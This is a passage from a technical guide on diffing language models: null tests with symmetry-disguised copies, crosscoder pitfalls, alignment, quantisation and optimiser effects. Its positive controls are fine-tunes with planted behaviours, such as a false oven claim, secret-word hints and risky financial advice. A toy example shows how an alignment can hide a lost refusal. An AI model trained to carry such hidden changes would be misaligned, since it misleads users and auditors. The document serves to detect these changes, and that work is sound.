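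3. **Compare the outputs.** Build and run both versions once in 32-bit and once in 64-bit arithmetic. The 64-bit numbers have 29 more bits of precision, so a gap caused by rounding should shrink by a factor of about 500 million. If the gap stays the same, the disguise changed the function, for instance because it used the wrong RoPE layout.
4. **Run the diff.** Use the same text, alignment method and thresholds as in the real comparison, and don't tell the method anything about the disguise.
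5. **Count what it reports.** Every reported change is a false positive.

Two details can cause errors in step 3. A random invertible matrix may stretch some directions thousands of times more than others, which magnifies rounding errors, so it is best to keep its singular values between about 0.5 and 2. The small constant inside RMSNorm must also be multiplied by the square of the stream's scale factor, or the outputs will differ slightly at any precision.

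If the diff fails the test, repeating it with one symmetry at a time shows which one causes the problem.

Several disguised copies give a significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats interpretability findings as hypothesis tests against null models. Let T be a summary of the diff, such as the number of latents it calls exclusive to one model. With B disguised copies, the estimated p-value is

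p = (1 + number of copies with T at least as large as in the real comparison) / (1 + B).

With 19 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Running that many comparisons is practical for a weight diff but takes a lot of compute if every run needs a new crosscoder. The null models in the paper serve a different purpose. They disrupt the computation under study, for example by randomising weights, whereas a disguised copy preserves it.

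*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tests optimisers with four kinds of paired models, and the same design works for diffs. The table adds a fifth kind, in which the two models differ by a known change.

| Second model | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Exact copy | Errors in the code and randomness in the method |
| Copy with changes of about 10⁻⁷ in the weights | Sensitivity to rounding |
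| Disguised copy | False positives from parameter symmetries |
| Disguised fine-tune with a known change | Whether the method still finds a real change |
| Model trained from other random weights | What the method reports for unrelated models |

### Hide a known change under the same disguise

A method that never reports a difference passes every null test, so the analyst also needs a positive control, a fine-tune whose main change is already known. The analyst diffs it against its base twice, once as it is and once after transforming its weights in a way that leaves its function unchanged. If the method finds the known change only in the untransformed version, the alignment has failed or has removed the change.

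In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) tested their diffing method on ten fine-tuned models that could serve as positive controls. One had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Others had learned to hint at a secret word, to prefer cats after training on number sequences, or to give risky financial advice. In all ten models, the method found a latent that controlled the trained behaviour, while an earlier crosscoder design did so in six.

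Kassem and colleagues call each failure of the earlier design a false positive, but a missed change is a false negative. Their results for single latents are more informative about false positives. Among the three most exclusive latents in each model, usually only the top one caused the behaviour. A high exclusivity rank is therefore not enough to show that a latent causes the behaviour.

None of these tests disguised the fine-tuned model, so they show only that the method finds real changes when the models share coordinates. It would also help to know how small a change the method can find. Multiplying the weight difference between base and fine-tune by 0.5 or 0.1 and adding the result to the base weights gives weaker changes to test.

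### What Delta-Crosscoder's null test covers

Delta-Crosscoder is a crosscoder for narrow fine-tuning, where the changes are small and ordinary crosscoders tend to use their latents for what the models share. It designates 20% of its latents as shared and adds a loss term that trains the other 80% to predict the activation difference Δ = b − a, where a is the base model's activation and b is the fine-tuned model's.

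The method ranks latents by their relative decoder norm,

R = ‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖),

where d_base and d_ft are the latent's two decoder columns. A value near 0.5 means that the latent is about equally strong in both models, and a value near 1 or 0 means that it belongs to one of them.

As a null test, Kassem and colleagues ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The relative norms of the non-shared latents all lay between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent had a causal effect. This is good evidence that the method doesn't report false differences between identical models. But they didn't test a permuted, rescaled or rotated copy, so the result doesn't cover symmetries.

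The difference matters for this method because its extra loss subtracts activations coordinate by coordinate. Between identical copies, Δ is exactly zero on every input. If Q is a random rotation of the stream, however,

‖Qa − a‖² = 2‖a‖² − 2aᵀQa ≈ 2‖a‖²,

since Qa is almost perpendicular to a in a wide stream. The non-shared latents would then have to model a difference with about twice the squared length of the activations themselves. They might do so with columns of equal length, in which case the relative norms would stay near 0.5 and the test would appear to succeed, although the latents described only the rotation. The method needs a test with a disguised copy before anyone uses it on models that may not share coordinates. For direct fine-tunes, like the ten in the paper, the identical-copy test is more relevant.

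### How crosscoders respond to rotation and scale

An ordinary crosscoder, which has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, can absorb a rotation completely. Suppose model B's activations change from h_B to Qh_B. Replacing the encoder E_B with E_BQᵀ, the decoder D_B with QD_B and the offset c_B with Qc_B gives

E_BQᵀ·Qh_B = E_Bh_B and Qĥ_B = QD_Bz + Qc_B.

Every latent activates exactly as before, and the squared error and the length of every decoder column are unchanged. The best possible crosscoder for the disguised model therefore gives the same diff as the best one for the original. A training run may find somewhat different latents because Adam depends on the choice of axes, so the analyst should compare the null result with the variation between random seeds.

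Some variants lose this property. In one design, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues mark some latents as shared and give each a single decoder column for both models. One column can't point in two directions, so these latents fail if the second model's stream is rotated.

Scale is a problem even for ordinary crosscoders. If model B's residual stream is c times as large as A's, B's decoder columns also have to be about c times as long. A latent that both models use equally then has

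R = 1/(1 + c),

which is 0.11 for c = 8. Real crosscoders find similar values for the latents they call exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, took the 500 latents most biased towards Llama in a comparison with Qwen, and their mean relative norm was 0.888, which corresponds to a column ratio of about 8. A scale difference of that size could make every shared latent look exclusive. It would also give B's reconstruction errors 64 times as much weight in the loss.

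Dividing each model's activations by their root-mean-square length before training removes both effects. This isn't enough for a crosscoder trained on the neurons of a feed-forward layer, because each neuron can have its own scale. If one neuron's activations are four times as large in B and another's are a quarter as large, latents that follow them have relative norms of 0.2 and 0.8, and no single factor applied to the whole layer can correct both. The analyst has to balance the neurons' incoming and outgoing weights first.

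The sparsity penalty can also make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. It may shrink one model's decoder column for the feature to zero, or split the feature into a separate latent for each model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) examined an independently trained crosscoder with 16,384 latents, 265 of which appeared to exist only in the chat model. On a measure of splitting, 17.7% of those 265 fell within the central 95% of the values for shared latents.

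The paper checks for such errors with latent scaling, which measures how strongly a latent's direction from the chat model is present in each model's activations. This check assumes that the two models share coordinates. If the base model's stream were rotated, the chat model's direction would explain almost nothing in it, and a shared latent would seem exclusive to the chat model. The analyst has to rotate the direction into the base model's coordinates before using it there.

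### Llama and Qwen: a diff without shared coordinates

Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, which differ in architecture, training and tokenizer, so no parameter symmetry can turn one into the other. Their crosscoder has to learn the correspondence between the models from their middle-layer activations on 100 million pairs of matched tokens.

Before training, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides its 131,072 latents into a shared set and a separate set for each model. A latent reserved for Llama has no connection to Qwen, so training can't turn it into a shared one.

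To check the shared part, the researchers moved steering vectors from Llama to Qwen:

1. They derived a steering vector in Llama without the crosscoder, for example one that makes the model sycophantic.
2. They found the shared latents whose Llama decoder columns had the highest cosine with this vector.
3. They averaged the same latents' Qwen columns, using the cosines as weights.
4. They added the result to Qwen's activations and read the answers.

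The translated sycophancy vector affected Qwen's behavior much as the original affected Llama's. The original vector's highest cosine with any of Llama's decoder columns was 0.38, so it was not just a copy of one latent. This supports the claim that the shared latents connect related directions in the two models. The method left the exclusive latents, which are the ones a diff reports, out of the translation, so this result doesn't test them.

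A positive control can use synthetic data, where the differences are known. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which existed in only one of two artificial models, and disguised the second model's concepts with a random affine map. A dedicated-feature crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder, especially when there were fewer latents than concepts. It usually also produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts misclassified as exclusive, and others matched no concept.

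Because the design fixes the number of exclusive latents in advance, that number is not evidence of a difference between the models. Two identical models would receive as many as Llama and Qwen. A null test of this method should therefore count only the latents that survive a later check.

For that check, the researchers fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's without using the crosscoder. They steered the first model with a latent's direction and the second with the mapped direction, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to judge how similar the effects were. A latent got the highest exclusivity score if the effects were completely different. This is useful additional evidence, but the linear map minimises the average error on ordinary activations, so it may transfer rare features badly even if both models have them.

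Most of the latents in the exclusive sets didn't correspond to meaningful behavioural differences, and Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method to screen for candidates and then verifying them. The latents that did correspond to meaningful differences included one in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. When they trained the same crosscoder with three random seeds, the Qwen latent appeared all three times and the Llama latent twice. They also caution that an exclusive latent shows a difference in representation. Llama may well know about the party's positions without having a matching direction for them.

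### Sort the remaining differences

Once a method has passed its controls, the differences it still reports have four likely causes:

| Cause | What the diff shows | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Failed matching | A neuron or head has a poor partner | Repeat the match from other starting points, and test it on the disguised copy |
| Redundant neurons | Neurons have no counterpart or very different weights | Remove the whole group and compare the outputs |
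| Different implementation | Parts differ but seem to do the same job together | Compare the output of the whole block, then of the whole model |
| Change of function | The models' outputs differ on some inputs | Transfer the suspected part and see whether the behaviour follows |

The checks go in this order because a bad match can look like any of the other causes. The disguised copy is especially useful for checking the matching, since the analyst knows every neuron's true partner in it. If the algorithm can't find a neuron's partner in a copy of the same model, its match for that neuron in another model isn't reliable either.

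When checking for redundancy, the analyst should remove neurons in groups, because removing one neuron of a cancelling pair changes the output but removing both doesn't. Duplicate neurons may jointly contribute to the output, so the analyst should sum their outgoing weights and compare the total with the other model's.

A different implementation is harder to recognise. The analyst can feed the same residual stream vectors, rotated where necessary, to the corresponding feed-forward block in each model. If the blocks' outputs match although their neurons differ, as in the two networks for the tent function, the difference is only inside the block. If the blocks' outputs differ but the models' final outputs match, the models may split the computation differently across layers.

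The two networks' outputs have to agree on a wide range of inputs, and comparing average losses isn't enough. Singh trained pairs of LoRA adapters on text from starting points that gave the same function. Their losses on new text ended within 0.0008 nats of each other, but their learned weight changes differed by 0.28 relative to their size, so the adapters were about equally good without being the same function.

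For a change of function, it is best to start with the inputs on which the models' output probabilities differ most. Copying a suspected head or neuron group from one aligned model into the other then shows how much of the difference it causes. Steering can provide similar evidence for a latent. When Kassem and colleagues added the baking latent's direction to the base model's activations, the model endorsed the false claim about the oven, which it otherwise rejected.

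### Features that turn during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may keep a feature but rotate its direction. If the feature's two decoder columns have the same length, their relative norm is 0.5 whatever the angle between them, so an analyst who looks only for exclusive latents will miss the change. Yet a 60° rotation produces an activation difference as large as the feature's own activation.

If all features turn together, a single rotation of the residual stream may explain the change. The analyst can test this with a Procrustes fit that pairs the two decoder columns of each shared latent, holding out some latents to check the fit. Latents whose columns remain far apart after the fit have turned relative to the other features.

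A feature's direction can turn without changing what the model does, because later layers may have adapted to the turn. Let d_A and d_B be the feature's directions in the two models, and let W_A and W_B be the same reading matrix in each, after folding and matching. The products W_Ad_A and W_Bd_B are the feature's contributions to that matrix's output. Rotating the axes of the residual stream doesn't change them, because the rotation cancels between the matrix and the direction. If the products agree for all the later reading matrices, later layers get the same input from the feature as before, and the turn is probably a different implementation of the same function. If they disagree for any matrix, the feature now has a different effect on at least one head or neuron.

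The analyst also needs to check for interference with other features. Suppose the feature was perpendicular to a second feature g and now has a cosine of 0.3 with it. A neuron that reads along g will then pick up 30% of the turned feature, even if nothing else in the model has changed.

### How a flexible alignment erases a real change

Alignment is supposed to remove only differences that leave the function unchanged, but it can also remove differences that change it. For example, a two-dimensional residual stream might represent whether a request is harmful and whether it is in French, and a later neuron might read the stream and make the model refuse.

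| | Harmful request | French text | Weights of the refusal neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Fine-tune | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The base model refuses harmful requests, while the fine-tune answers them and refuses requests in French. But swapping the coordinates for harmfulness and French is an orthogonal transformation, so a Procrustes fit maps one model's activations onto the other's with zero error. An analyst who compares only the aligned activations will conclude nothing has changed.

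A crosscoder can fail in the same way. One latent can represent harmful requests in both models and another can represent French, each with two decoder columns of equal length, one per model. Separate decoders can keep a rotation that leaves the function unchanged from showing up as a difference, but they can also hide this change.

The change reappears if the analyst applies the same swap to the whole model. A parameter symmetry would also have changed the refusal neuron's weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). They are still (1, 0), so the weight diff shows a difference at that neuron. A parameter symmetry never changes a model's function, so it can move a functional difference between two models from one set of weights to another, but it can't erase it.

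More flexible alignments can hide more:

| Alignment | Real changes it can hide |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| One rotation applied to all the weights | None, although it can move them to other matrices |
| Separate rotation of the activations at each layer | Features that turn relative to the parts that read them |
| Separate linear map at each layer | Also changes in the strength of features and in the angles between them |
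| Separate linear map and offset at each layer | Also changes in the average activation |

An alignment with a fitted offset subtracts the average activation difference, which can remove useful information. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, that average revealed the topic of the fine-tuning.

A good rule is to use the least flexible alignment that passes the null test, then use the positive control to check that a known change still appears in the diff after alignment.

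### Rounding can make an empty difference real

Two models that differ only by a rotation compute the same function as long as the arithmetic is precise enough. Quantisation, which stores weights or activations with fewer bits, ends this equivalence. In its simplest form, b-bit quantisation rounds every entry of a vector v to a multiple of the step

Δ = max|vᵢ| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

Rounding the vector (7, 0.4) to 4 bits uses a step of 1 and gives (7, 0). Rotating the vector by 45° first gives (4.67, 5.23), which rounds to (4.49, 5.23) with a step of 0.75. Rotating that back gives (6.87, 0.53). If the original vector holds a neuron's weights, the two rounded versions output 0 and 0.53 for the input (0, 1), although both output 0.4 before rounding.

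Rotation often helps because it spreads unusually large values over many coordinates, which allows a smaller rounding step. But some rotations help much more than others. In *SpinQuant*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B, each time rounding the weights and activations to 4 bits. The rotated models were equivalent before rounding, but afterwards their average accuracy on reasoning tasks differed by up to 13 percentage points. With random Hadamard matrices, which are orthogonal matrices whose entries all have the same absolute value, the gap still reached 6 points.

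*QuaRot* compared Hadamard rotations with ordinary random rotations on the same model. The model's perplexity was 5.47 before quantisation. At 4 bits, it was 6.10 with a Hadamard rotation and 7.45 with a random one. *DFRot* (2024) traces the Hadamard advantage to a few tokens with extremely large activations. When those tokens stayed at 16-bit precision, the advantage disappeared.

Learned rotations show the same effect. In addition to the weight-only results described earlier, Bento and Seabra rounded both the weights and activations of their two models to 4 bits, with a separate step size for every 128 activations.

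| Model | Perplexity before rounding, both versions | 4 bits, no rotation | 4 bits, learned rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 9.56 | 199.3 | 61.2 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 4.08 | 9.25 | 6.73 |

These perplexities come from a single passage of 2,048 tokens, so their exact values are uncertain. Better perplexity didn't always mean better task performance. Average accuracy on five reasoning tasks rose from 39.95% to 42.25% for Qwen but fell from 60.86% to 59.40% for LLaMA.

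An analyst should compare the unquantised weights if they are available. If only quantised models are available, rounding will have introduced differences in function that no alignment can remove. A null test can estimate the size of these differences. The analyst takes a similar unquantised model, applies a weight symmetry to a copy of it, quantises the original and the copy in the same way, and measures how far their outputs diverge.

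### Further training can separate equivalent models

Depending on the symmetry and the optimiser, two equivalent models can also stop being equivalent when training continues, even with the same data in the same order. Plain gradient descent preserves a rotation because the gradient rotates with the weights, but Adam doesn't because it scales each weight's update separately.

A two-dimensional head with a single number as input can show the difference. Let its query and key weights both be (1, 0), so their inner product is 1. Rotating both by 45° gives (0.707, 0.707) and leaves the product at 1. Suppose the loss has slope 1 with respect to this product, and the learning rate is 0.1.

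| Starting weights | Product before | After a gradient step | After Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| (0.707, 0.707) | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

In the first version, Adam moves only one query weight and one key weight, because the others have zero gradient. In the rotated version, it moves all four weights by 0.1, so the product falls further. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) makes the same argument for rotations of the residual stream.

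Singh tested this with small transformers that learned addition modulo 47. The two models in each pair initially differed only by a rotation inside each attention head. With Adam, their outputs diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times as much as the outputs of a pair that differed by tiny random changes. By the end of training, their QK products differed by 56%. With stochastic gradient descent, and with a version of Adam that uses one scale for all weights, the rotated pairs diverged only through rounding error.

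Alignment couldn't undo this separation. In models trained on text with Adam, averaging the weights of a rotated pair after a Procrustes fit raised the loss by 0.052 nats. The increase was zero for pairs that started with only tiny random differences, so the initial rotation led to a different solution.

A different solution is not necessarily worse. *Adam Exploits $\ell_\infty$-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) found that Adam trains a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 significantly worse after a rotation of its parameter space, but that rotation mixed weights from all over the model, which no parameter symmetry does. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) found that performance falls further as rotations mix more of the parameters, while rotating each output neuron's incoming weights separately does not hurt performance. A residual-stream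 rotation acts in this milder way on the matrices that read from the stream.

Rescaling is different because it affects even plain gradient descent. Take the neuron from the earlier example, with incoming weight 1, outgoing weight 3 and loss ½(ua − 2)². One step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the product ua from 3 to 2.03. If the weights are 10 and 0.3 instead, the product is still 3, but the same step changes it to about −7. Weight decay also affects rescaled models differently when it is part of the loss. Bento and Seabra prove that only orthogonal transformations leave the sum of squared weights unchanged for every weight matrix.

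The risk seems smaller for models that share some training. In Singh's experiments, averaging copies fine-tuned from the public GPT-2-small weights did not hurt performance, and neither did averaging copies that had shared a short initial phase of training.

For a positive control, the analyst should fine-tune the model before disguising it. If the disguise comes first, training can turn it into a real change, which the diff will correctly report.
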